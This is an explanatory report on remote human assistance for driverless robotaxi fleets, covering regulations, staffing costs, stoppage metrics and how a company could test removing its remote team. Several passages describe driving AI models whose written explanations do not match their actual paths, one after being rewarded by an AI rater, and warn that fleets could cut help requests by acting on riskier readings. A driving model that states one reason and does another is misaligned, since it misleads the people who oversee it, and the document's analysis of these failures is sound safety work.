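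Japan's law is closer to Germany's. Since April 2023, a company has been able to run a Level 4 service with a permit from the local public safety commission. The company must appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor", who either rides in the car or works at remote monitoring equipment. A remote supervisor must monitor whether that equipment is working and end the automated operation at once if it isn't. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. The supervisor doesn't have to be able to steer the car remotely.

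China's transport ministry went further in its trial guidance of December 2023. It let companies use remote safety officers instead of people aboard fully automated taxis if the city government agreed, but required at least one officer for every three cars. Regulators have since relaxed this limit, and WeRide reportedly had 40 cars per operator in 2025, far more than the old rule allowed.

A fixed ratio can make better software almost worthless as a way to save on staff. At one officer for every three cars, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. With the assumptions used earlier, $30 an hour and four million miles a week, they would cost:

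1,000 × 168 × $30 / 4,000,000 = $1.26 a mile

That is about half the cost of putting a safety monitor in every car, and the cost would stay the same even if the cars stopped requesting help. A staffing ratio guarantees spare staff for a blackout, but a rule on how quickly companies must respond would do that more directly and let companies with better cars employ fewer people.

### What California requires

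California has two regulators for robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. The new rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026 left the commission's requirements unchanged, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

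The DMV's requirement for a communication link leaves companies room to limit the human role. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, in the last draft before adoption, requires the link to let the car seek and receive remote support "as applicable". The company must also monitor the car and the link continuously over a redundant network, but the "system and process" for doing this could be mostly software. The company decides how many people will respond when a car reaches a minimal risk condition, and must describe that number, where they work and how quickly they will act.

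California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft whose staffing rules also apply to commercial fleets, requires companies that use remote assistants to give them certain powers. An assistant must be able to stop the car in its current path and keep it there, immobilize it, and follow instructions from first responders. These powers go beyond giving advice that the car can refuse. They also prevent a company from protecting its cars against intruders by closing the connection altogether.

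The industry won some changes. After companies objected that the proposed roles didn't match industry standards, the California DMV rewrote its definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers to follow SAE International's, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Remote assistants need a valid driver's license, but it can be from another country, which allows Waymo to keep using its centers in the Philippines.

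Fatigue rules limit remote drivers of heavy trucks to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California does limit the hours of ordinary taxi drivers.

A 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, makes it very hard for a company to argue that it needs no remote staff, even though the DMV's wording about the link might allow that argument on its own. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to run an emergency telephone line whenever their driverless cars are on public roads, however well the cars drive. Staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a voice device that connects nearby officials to "a remote human operator", in the words of the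 California Assembly Transportation Committee.

The law was meant to help police and firefighters deal with cars that have no driver to talk to. The office of Assemblymember Ting, who wrote the bill, published a statement from the San Francisco Fire Department calling it a critical first step (Office of Assemblymember Ting, 2024). The blackout of December 2025 showed why the department wanted the law. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that day and spent nearly an hour on hold during one of the calls.

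Officials can now also declare an area off limits during an emergency. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Software could probably relay that order faster than a person.

These rules don't guarantee that a stuck car will move, even if the company answers every call immediately. The 30-second rule took effect three days before the July 4 gridlock in San Francisco, when tow trucks took hours to reach some Waymos.

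The DMV does have better ways to respond afterwards. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Since April 2026 it has also been able to limit a fleet's size, hours or roads, or require a person in the car. In November 2026 it barred driverless Waymos from freeways without suspending their service on city streets. Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no set penalty, and the Assembly committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with one.

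### Two ways to count a stopped car

California's regulators also disagree about which stops matter. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" by three conditions:

1. The car has stopped.
2. It can't proceed without outside assistance.
3. The stop lasts at least 30 seconds for fleet totals, or two minutes for a detailed report on the incident.

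Stopping at a red light or to pick up a passenger doesn't count as a stoppage event. A car that drives away by itself after receiving remote advice can still have had one, because remote advice counts as outside assistance. Detailed reports must include whether the car blocked a crosswalk, a bus or a fire station.

The DMV instead counts "vehicle immobilizations", in which a car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits half an hour in an intersection for an answer and then drives off does not count.

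Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the blackout led to at most 63 retrievals, and even fewer would have met the DMV's definition of immobilization, because some of the retrieved cars had parked out of traffic. The Assembly committee's paper gives the blackout as an example of immobilization, although most of the stopped cars wouldn't have qualified.

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox had asked the commission to count only retrievals, because cars stop for many reasons that don't indicate a safety problem. San Francisco suggested that reports of every call for remote assistance could be useful. The commission chose a definition between the two. Waymo still objects that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received.

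Not every stoppage event should be treated as a failure. But the DMV's count has a worse flaw as a measure of how much a fleet depends on its remote team, because it leaves out stops where remote advice gets the car moving again. If a company removed its team, immobilizations could rise sharply even if its cars needed help no more often than before.

### Texas, Arizona and Congress

Texas and Arizona are much more permissive. Neither sets a staffing ratio or special license and training requirements for remote assistants. Both expect companies to give emergency services a plan for dealing with their cars, including how to reach a "fleet support specialist" while the cars are operating, so a company would still need someone to answer those calls. Texas added the emergency plan provision in a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, which also requires companies to get state authorization before running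 driverless commercial services.

A 2017 Texas law assigns legal responsibility without requiring a remote worker to approve anything. It treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car, so police can cite the owner.

There is no federal standard for remote staff. In a letter dated March 31, 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked NHTSA to investigate how driverless-car companies use them. Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but he objected to the companies' secrecy and the lack of common standards.

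The Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill on where remote assistants work, their qualifications, latency (which companies now set for themselves) and what companies must report. The bill would regulate remote teams but might not require companies to have them. No such bill appears to have become law, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have opened the industry-wide investigation he requested.

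Congress hasn't settled the wider rules for driverless cars either. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that doesn't appear to have passed, would require companies to prepare a documented argument that their cars are safe and limit what states can regulate. If a law like it passed, courts might have to decide whether a state's requirement for a human on the phone regulates the vehicle or the business running it.

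### Minneapolis and the person at the wheel

A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require robotaxi companies to get a city license and keep a licensed driver in every car, within immediate reach of the controls at all times. Companies would have to pay the driver at least the minimum wage. In Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, council member Robin Wonsley says the proposal is about public safety and protecting immigrant workers from automation.

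Waymo calls the requirement for a driver in the car "a de facto ban", which is nearly true for a driverless service. A driver paid about $16 an hour in a car averaging 12 mph would add $1.33 a mile in wages alone. A Cybercab would also have no ordinary controls for the driver to use.

On September 29, 2026, a committee of the whole council voted 7–4 to advance the ordinance, according to KRFO's *Minneapolis Moves to Require Human Monitors in Driverless Cars*. It still faced a final council vote and the mayor's decision. Overriding a veto takes nine of the council's 13 votes, so seven supporters wouldn't be enough. Waymo was still testing in the city with people at the wheel and hadn't set a date for public rides.

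California's legislature passed a bill with a similar requirement for heavy vehicles in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The California Air Resources Board (2024) describes the bill as requiring driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds to operate with a human safety operator aboard.

The safety case for such rules weakens as the cars improve and their supervisors become less attentive. But if the purpose is to keep a driver employed, a safer car is no reason to drop the rule. The city would then have to weigh the driver's wages against higher fares and any injuries driverless cars could have prevented.

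### Could software do these jobs?

Software could eventually take over most of the German supervisor's approvals. In the fallen-branch example, the car lacks permission to break a rule. Legislators could write an exception into the traffic code that lets any vehicle cross a solid line to pass an obstruction when the way is clear. Engineers would then need to make the car apply the exception correctly.

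A faulty car may not recognize that it should stop, so the order has to come from outside the driving software. It could come from a separate automatic system or a police officer's device, so a remote human isn't strictly necessary. But somebody has to decide what to do when the automatic system and the driving software disagree, and an automatic system that stops cars too readily would cause traffic jams.

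A voice system could answer an emergency call faster than any employee and tell a firefighter how to disengage the car. It would be less useful for an unusual request, such as withdrawing every car from a district. When San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive during the blackout, he needed someone with the authority to change what the fleet was doing. A company could give software some of that authority, but the mayor would still want a person to call if the software rejected his request.

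A driverless car can't be punished, pay damages or explain itself to a court. That is a good reason to make a person responsible for what it does, but it doesn't justify requiring that person to sit at a remote workstation. British law holds organizations responsible and can also punish managers who give regulators false safety information. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper already has to compensate victims.

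Holding the remote worker responsible can even shift too much blame away from the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the Austin school bus had only the view and the question that Waymo's system provided. If a court held only the agent responsible, Waymo would have less reason to improve either.

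A named supervisor may still be useful if that person can refuse to let cars operate and the company can't easily overrule the decision. A worker who approves maneuvers under time pressure doesn't have that power. For accountability, the law would do better to require a senior person who can suspend the service than many workers who approve maneuvers.

Meeting the remaining duty to answer emergency calls would take far fewer people than remote assistance does today. If all 31 of the dispatchers' calls during the blackout had come within three hours and taken ten minutes each, five people would have answered about 97 percent of them immediately, according to the Erlang formula. Keeping five on duty around the clock takes about 21 full-time employees, compared with nearly 300 for Waymo's 70 posts.

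## What a fleet would need before its remote team could go

Even if the law required a driverless fleet to staff only an emergency telephone line, a company would have to meet five conditions before closing its remote assistance centers. Together, they would show that its cars could manage without human guidance and that someone would still do the rest of the team's work.

| Condition | Possible test | Evidence by December 2026 |
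|---|---|---|
| The car settles the cases that now produce requests | Replay past requests without the human answers | Waymo says its cars resolve most requests first; outsiders can't check the rest |
| It registers doubt when it is wrong | Show it rare scenes with a known right action and count its confident mistakes | Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes |
| It stops in a sensible place and restarts without advice | Cut its connection at random moments during supervised driving | Companies describe how their cars stop but say little about restarting |
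| The fleet copes when a whole district fails | Simulate hundreds of cars losing signals, power or network together | Mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan |
| Someone or something deals with riders, police and towing | Hold drills with passengers, officers and tow crews | People still do most of this work |

### Where current cars fall short

Driverless cars still can't reliably handle closed lanes. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reported the state's ban in November. Waymo had already tried two rounds of fixes before the ban.

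The hardest condition to meet may be that a car can detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* lists this first among five challenges for driverless fleets and attributes many robotaxi incidents to cars failing to recognize that they needed help. Koopman's example is freshly poured concrete, which cars from two companies have driven into.

Restarting gets less attention than stopping. If Motional's agents can't resolve a situation, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. A car with no team would need its own rule for when to set off again. It could safely resume after a brief network dropout, but it might not be safe to resume after a camera failed and recovered, because the camera may fail again.

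A test of stopping also has to count the harm to people outside the car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of bad stops. In one from 2023, about ten robotaxis halted together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In another from 2024, several cars pulled over during a storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The Austin cars were following their safety response to bad weather, so a test that only checked whether they had stopped would have passed them.

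To test for a district-wide failure, Waymo could start with the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025. It has records of 829 cars in the blacked-out area and could simulate that evening with no remote staff answering the cars' requests. It could then run a small drill, cutting the connection to a group of supervised cars on the same few streets.

Even when a car drives well, passengers and police need to be able to explain a problem to a person, or to a voice system that can move the car. Tandon and colleagues, for example, describe a car that finds a curb ramp for a wheelchair user but doesn't recognize that construction equipment is blocking it. IEEE P3474, a draft standard that the review discusses, would at least provide common scenarios and measures for testing whether people can understand and predict what a machine does.

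### Driving models that reason in words

A person who has never seen a mattress on a freeway ramp can still work out what to do about it. Some engineers hope to give cars a similar ability by building driving software on models trained on text and images as well as driving data.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model of this kind. The model takes video from two front cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and plans about six seconds of driving. This took 99 milliseconds in a test car. A car at 65 mph travels about 3 m in that time.

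NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of driving data from 25 countries. It first trained the model to imitate human driving, using 700,000 video clips with explanations attached. Then it had the model practice, and rewarded explanations that a second AI model rated highly. This reward alone raised the average rating from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the explanations matched the planned paths less often (the consistency score fell from 0.62 to 0.53). When NVIDIA also rewarded explanations that matched the paths, the consistency score rose to 0.85.

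To see whether the reasoning helped, NVIDIA compared the model with a version that only planned paths. On difficult recorded scenes, the reasoning model's path was on average 0.87 m from the one the human driver took, compared with 0.99 m without reasoning. Both versions would do worse on the road than these figures suggest, because each proposed six paths and NVIDIA counted only the one closest to the human driver's. A car on the road has to choose one path without a human driver's path to compare it with.

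The simulated driving tests are more relevant. In 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, the car left the drivable area in 11 percent, down from 17 percent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, a change well within the margin of error. The better model still averaged only half a kilometer between such events. NVIDIA chose these scenes for their difficulty, so ordinary driving would go far better, but fleets have remote teams to handle difficult scenes.

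The explanations themselves may be weak evidence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether four driving models' paths followed their stated reasons. Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model, wrote that it would go left or right in 155 scenes. Its path ended on the stated side in 71 of them, slightly less than the half expected by chance. Another model, AutoVLA, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes.

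The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, because its explanations sometimes describe a slight nudge around an obstacle, and a bend in the road could carry the car to the other side anyway. But Manalu and colleagues also rewrote the models' explanations to reverse the decision while leaving the video unchanged. Alpamayo-1.5's path then shifted less than a fifth as far as it did when they blanked the cameras.

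A car can reasonably follow its cameras instead of a false sentence in its own commentary, but this means it could also write "lane closed ahead" and then enter the lane. Anyone deciding whether to remove a remote team should therefore judge the car by the path it takes and ignore its commentary.

### Practice on rare events

More recordings of ordinary driving may not help much. When NVIDIA increased the number of training clips from 100,000 to 500,000, the error in the model's planned paths fell by about 13 percent. Going from 500,000 to 2 million clips reduced the error by less than another 1 percent. NVIDIA used a small model and kept the total amount of training fixed, so a bigger model trained for longer might have gained more from the extra clips. Still, the result suggests that engineers need to select scenes based on what a model can learn from them.

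Engineers can create such scenes in simulation. NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, rebuilds a recorded street in 3D, so the driving software can take a different path from the original car and receive the images its cameras would have captured. Engineers could rebuild one closed ramp this way, then move the cones, hide a sign or add a police car to produce hundreds of closures from a single recording.

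Camera footage can already be edited fairly realistically. Manalu and colleagues removed objects such as stopped trucks from real footage, and five reviewers gave the best of three editing methods an average of 4.6 out of 5. After the edits, the models' explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, though their paths didn't always follow the new explanations. The same technique could remove a "ramp closed" sign to test whether a car still recognizes the closure from the cones.

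Practice can also make a model safer. NVIDIA was already rewarding its model for reasoning and matching. When it added a penalty for unsafe plans, such as those that would have led to a collision, the rate of close encounters fell from 6.2 to 3.7 percent. The model practiced on recorded scenes, so this result is stronger evidence for penalizing mistakes than for inventing new events.

A company would do better to test a car on whole kinds of events left out of its training. Testing it on slight variations of scenes it practiced could easily lead the company to overestimate it. For example, engineers could train the car on closures marked with cones and barrels, then test it on a traffic break, in which police cars hold back traffic without cones. If the car does well on many kinds of events it never practiced, it will probably cope better with those nobody thought of.

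### Live data on closures and outages

A car that can look up a road closure doesn't have to recognize it from the cones. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes some models that retrieve rare traffic rules or earlier risky encounters, and others that use separate tools such as map queries and rule checkers. According to the survey, retrieval also creates a new way to fail, because the model can retrieve outdated or misleading information and reason confidently from it.

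A list of closures could reduce the number of construction zones that driverless cars misread. Waymo has said that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If they misread 1 in 1,000, for example, they would make about ten mistakes a day. A list that included 90 percent of closures would reduce this to about one, provided that the cars were no more likely to misread the closures missing from the list than the others. They probably would be more likely to, because a crew that closes a lane at short notice may have neither registered the closure nor put out all the signs.

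A company can test its data by recording every closure its cars encounter and checking how long each took to appear on the list and how long it stayed there after the road reopened. It also has to decide what a car does when the list and the sensors conflict. Avoiding the road whenever either one indicates a closure is safer, but it causes some unnecessary detours.

Planned closures put little strain on the network, since the car can download them before it sets off. In a power cut, though, the car may lose its connection just as the traffic lights go dark. Software could infer a blackout from several dark lights in a row, without waiting for someone to mark the district on a map.

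### Spare hardware and prepared stops

A car that can't call for help needs enough equipment still working after a fault to reach a sensible stopping place. Waymo's letter to Markey describes redundant computers, sensors and software. Engineers can test these backups by switching off a computer, a camera or part of the brakes while the car drives on a closed track.

Backups protect very well against independent failures. Suppose each of two computers fails once every 10,000 hours, and the car needs a minute to park after the first failure. In a fleet of 2,000 cars driving around the clock, both computers in a car would fail within the same minute about once every 170 years. But if 1 percent of failures disabled both computers at once, perhaps through overheating or a power fault, cars would lose both about 35 times a year. Engineers therefore gain more from separating the power supplies and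 cooling than from adding a third identical computer.

Two computers running the same software will also misread the same cones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for detecting unfamiliar situations, describes a design by Musau and colleagues that avoids part of this problem. A separate program calculates which states the machine could reach in the next few moments, and gives control to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This should be better at preventing collisions than traffic violations, because the program may classify entering an empty closed lane as safe.

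Choosing where to stop can take too long in an emergency. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a method in which a robot uses a model trained on images and text to identify possible stopping places. A query to such a model can take several seconds, and a car at 30 mph covers 40 m in three seconds. The robot therefore queries the model regularly during normal operation and stores the locations, so it can retrieve one immediately when something goes wrong. A car using this method would also have to check that nobody had since parked in the stored location.

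### AI in place of the remote worker

A company might instead let its cars keep requesting help and have an AI model answer. The closest published system is *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), built to help remote staff decide which car to look at first. It doesn't answer requests, but it does assess a car's surroundings and plan from a data center, which is part of the work of answering them.

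The car sends FleetAgent its planned path and a list of the lanes and objects it has detected. This takes about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for a full set of camera images. FleetAgent then describes the scene, evaluates the plan and rates how urgently a person should intervene on a scale from 0 to 10.

FleetAgent's rating was either too low or more than two points too high in 12 percent of 1,982 test cases. OpenAI's older GPT-4o model failed in 14 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the kind of input. The 12 percent figure combines missed emergencies with false alarms, so it doesn't show how many dangerous plans FleetAgent underrated. Peng and colleagues tested FleetAgent only on recorded data, without live cars or remote staff.

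FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, and sending the message over a public 5G network took another 0.08 to 0.2 seconds. A model that answered this quickly would handle surges very well. Under the earlier assumptions about the San Francisco blackout, a team would have needed about 174 people working at once. At 4.4 seconds per answer, about 26 copies of the model could do the same work, and a data center could start them within minutes.

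FleetAgent might be worse than a remote human at giving the right answer. It receives only what the car has detected, so if the car misses a row of cones, they won't be in the message. A person watching the video could still see them. Sending the images to FleetAgent would solve this, but that took 0.8 to 1 second on public 5G in Peng and colleagues' tests, and it would put a heavy load on the network just when many cars needed help. A single model could also give the same wrong answer to every car at a closure, while several people would probably not all make the same mistake.

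An AI in a data center also leaves the cars just as dependent on the network. If a lost connection caused the stoppage in Wuhan, replacing the remote workers with software would not have prevented it. Moving the AI into the car removes that dependence, but the AI then becomes part of the driving system and has to meet the same conditions as the rest of it.

### Withholding the answer

The most direct way to find out whether cars need human answers is to withhold them. A company could do this in four steps:

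1. Log each request with the sensor data, the car's intended action, the human answer and what happened next.
2. Replay the scene in simulation without the answer, using the software that would run in a fleet with no team.
3. Have reviewers decide on the correct action from the full recording, before they see what the simulated car did.
4. Sort the results into correct actions, harmless waits, harmful waits and wrong moves, and compare them with the results the real team achieved.

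Most of the records already exist. Waymo and Tesla log their remote workers' actions, and May Mobility adds its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log. When agents could have handled a session better, May Mobility turns it into a simulation to train them, so it could presumably also build simulations from sessions to test its cars.

The reviewers in the third step matter because remote agents sometimes give wrong answers. Koopman describes a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection and had a mishap involving a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. A company that treated its agents' answers as correct would penalize a car for staying put in that situation.

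Waymo could begin with an easier comparison. Its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before the agent answers. If agents finished some of those answers anyway, Waymo could compare them with the cars' decisions without simulation or risk to the public. This would leave out the requests that matter most, which are the ones the cars couldn't resolve in time.

Simulation is harder for those requests because the car may do something quite different from what it did in the recording. In NVIDIA's tests, the other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the simulated car did. If the simulated car stops where the real one drove on, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have braked. The test therefore needs simulated road users who react. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 m from its recorded path. That is a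 sensible way to avoid distorted images, but a car without advice might take another street.

A smaller trial on real roads can check the simulation. The software withholds the remote team's answer, and a safety monitor in the car intervenes only to prevent something unacceptable. The monitor will sometimes step in before it is clear what the car would have done, so reviewers have to treat those cases as uncertain, not as successes.

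### How many requests to withhold

Waymo's cars have about 0.2 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles than human drivers. Suppose a company with the same record wants to be 95 percent confident that removing its team would cost no more than a tenth of this advantage, or 0.02 crashes per million miles. With one request every 100 miles, the invented rate used earlier, its cars send 10,000 requests per million miles. No more than 1 in 500,000 withheld answers can then lead to a serious crash. By the rule of three, the company needs this many withheld requests without such a crash:

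3 × 500,000 = 1,500,000

Doing the whole test on the road would take 150 million supervised miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week would cover that distance in about nine months, but the safety monitors would cost $375 million at the earlier figure of $2.50 a mile. Most of the test therefore has to happen in simulation.

Even 1.5 million may be far too few, because requests often come in groups. If 20 cars ask about the same cones, the company learns much less than it would from 20 different scenes. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by:

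1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of requests per scene, and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the multiplier is 10.5, so the company would need nearly 16 million requests. Collecting them would take about seven and a half years.

By then the company would have replaced the software many times. It can replay old requests for help with each new version, but requests that engineers have used to improve the software are no longer a fair test of it, so the company would have to set some aside for testing.

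Measuring the rate of more common failures takes much less data. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 withheld answers leave a car blocking a lane for two minutes, a company would need only 3,000 independent replays without such a failure. It could publish that result long before it could draw any conclusions about serious injuries.

The test still can't detect errors the cars don't notice, because it only covers driving in which a car requested help. The company would also have to review a random sample of driving without requests.

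### Why fewer requests can mislead

Waymo expects its requests per mile to keep falling and plans to adjust its staffing accordingly. The decline so far may well reflect better software. The cars could also, at little risk, stop sending requests when they can confidently proceed.

But a company can also reduce requests without improving its software, by letting its cars act on less certain readings of the road. Suppose a fleet sends 10,000 requests per million miles, and in 9,000 of these cases the car's reading has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being wrong. If engineers let the cars act on those readings without asking, requests fall by 90 percent and the cars make three more wrong moves per million miles.

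Koopman also argues that counting requests for help works against safety if managers press engineers to minimize them, because the cars may then fail to request help when they should. A freeway incident in which the car never requested help would not raise the request rate.

To tell the two explanations apart, a company could run last year's software and this year's on the same new recordings, pick out the scenes in which only last year's version requests help, and have reviewers check what this year's version does instead. If it acts correctly in those scenes, the decline in requests is real progress.

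### A few mapped streets or every road

A company could remove remote assistance from a small area much sooner than from every road. On a five-mile campus loop, for example, engineers can test the cars at every crossing, suspend the service in a storm and keep a roadside worker ten minutes away. The cars could also drive quite cautiously, because a short wait there does little harm. The company would still rely on a roadside worker in place of its remote assistants, but that may be worthwhile for a small fleet.

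Operating without a remote team across a whole city is much harder, even with a detailed map. The road closures, traffic breaks and dark signals that Waymo's cars encountered were all in places where it already operated. A map helps with the permanent parts of a road, but cars mostly need advice about what has changed that day.

In Auto.cz's interview *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr*, Gabriel Seiberth, an automated-driving specialist at the engineering company EDAG, considers it technically impossible to build a car that works everywhere without preparation such as mapping. He argues that today's AI models stop learning once their training ends and fail in situations that their training didn't include. Adding more examples can't solve this, he says, because the world can change in endless ways, and in a fleet of ten million cars even an extremely rare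 event happens every day. People handle unfamiliar situations by drawing analogies, an ability that Seiberth thinks current AI systems lack and can't acquire.

The point about large fleets is correct, but "impossible" is too strong. A model that has stopped learning can still apply what it learned to a new scene. NVIDIA's reasoning model did somewhat better on hard scenes than the version without reasoning, which would be surprising if there were a firm limit on what a fixed model can handle. A Level 5 car may also stop, for example to wait out a snowstorm. But a car allowed to drive anywhere may stop on a mountain road three hours from the nearest depot, where a minute of remote advice would be far more useful than it is downtown.

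### What people in the field expect

Koopman predicts that companies won't eliminate human involvement this decade, and probably not in the next, unless there is a major innovation. Newer AI models may handle more rare events, but Koopman thinks they won't be enough to make the cars acceptably safe any time soon. Even cars that are safe enough will sometimes stop mid-trip because they can't safely continue, and somebody will have to help them.

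The argument about stranded cars is more convincing than the dates. A cautious car will always stop sometimes, but it's hard to predict how well driving software will work in the late 2030s when the models in this section are at most about a year old. The prediction is also about removing people entirely, so a few small services without remote assistants would be weak evidence against it.

Many other experts agree with Koopman. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a prevailing consensus among academic and industry experts that cars will need remote human help in complex traffic for the foreseeable future. The paper bases this on four earlier works, not a poll, and it presents a new interface for remote workers, which 14 experienced operators evaluated. People who design tools for remote staff have some reason to expect that those staff will still be needed, though they may be right.

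Missy Cummings's criticism in Futurism is about today's cars. She argues that companies hide their request figures because the figures would look bad. Secrecy is weak evidence for that, because a company with excellent figures might also want to keep them from competitors. But a company could easily prove Cummings wrong by publishing good results from a withholding test, and none is known to have done so.

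Tesla and Waymo both plan to keep remote staff. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says it "will continue to build robust remote assistance operations" as its service grows. Waymo expects to need less help per mile, but plans to keep a mix of local and international remote staff as it expands around the world.

Companies may never have a strong reason to remove their remote teams entirely. Koopman argues that the race that matters commercially is to reduce human attention until the service is profitable, without a catastrophe along the way. On the earlier assumptions, Waymo's remote team costs about 9 cents a mile. If requests per mile fell tenfold and staffing fell in proportion, the cost would be about a cent a mile, and a company might reasonably keep the team as insurance at that price.
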